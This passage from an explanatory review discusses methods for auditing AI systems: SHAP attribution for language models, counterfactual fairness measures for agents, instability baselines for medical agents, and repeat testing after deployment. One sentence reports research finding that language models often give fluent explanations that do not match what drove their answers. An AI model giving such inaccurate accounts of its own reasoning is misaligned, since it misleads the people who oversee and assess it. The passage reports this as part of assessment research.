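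Explanation tools are harder to transfer to language models. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, pointed out that the mathematics behind SHAP assumes the same input always produces the same output, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. The credits for individual words may then not add up to the total effect. Storing and reusing each answer fixes this. An exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because it needs an answer for every combination of words, which is over a million for a text of twenty words.

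Asking a model to explain itself takes less effort, but language models often give fluent explanations that do not match what drove their answers, according to research cited in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025). Wang and Song therefore treated the models' reasons as stated rules, which may differ from how the models reach their answers.

With agents, an assessor has to compare actions as well as scores. *AgentFairBench* (2026) does this with two measures from *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), which tests software that grades call-centre conversations. The measures are how often a swap changes the decision and the average size of the change in score, regardless of direction. An assessor needs both. In PwC's religion figures, the average change would be at least 4.4 points, but no decision would change if every sentence's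 score stayed on the same side of the cut-off.

PwC's classifier gives a tweet the same score every time, so any change after a swap comes from the swap. An agent, however, may act differently on two runs of an identical case, so a change after a swap may be random. *Instability Floors* (2026), which deals with medical agents, therefore measures how often an agent's actions change when nothing about the patient has changed. Changes after a swap are evidence of bias only if they happen more often than this.

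An agent's behaviour can also change after release, for example when a supplier updates the underlying model, so an assessor would have to repeat these tests. Pratt writes in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust* that repeat testing is still uncommon. Assessors at a workshop told Pratt that they do most of their work before a system goes into use.
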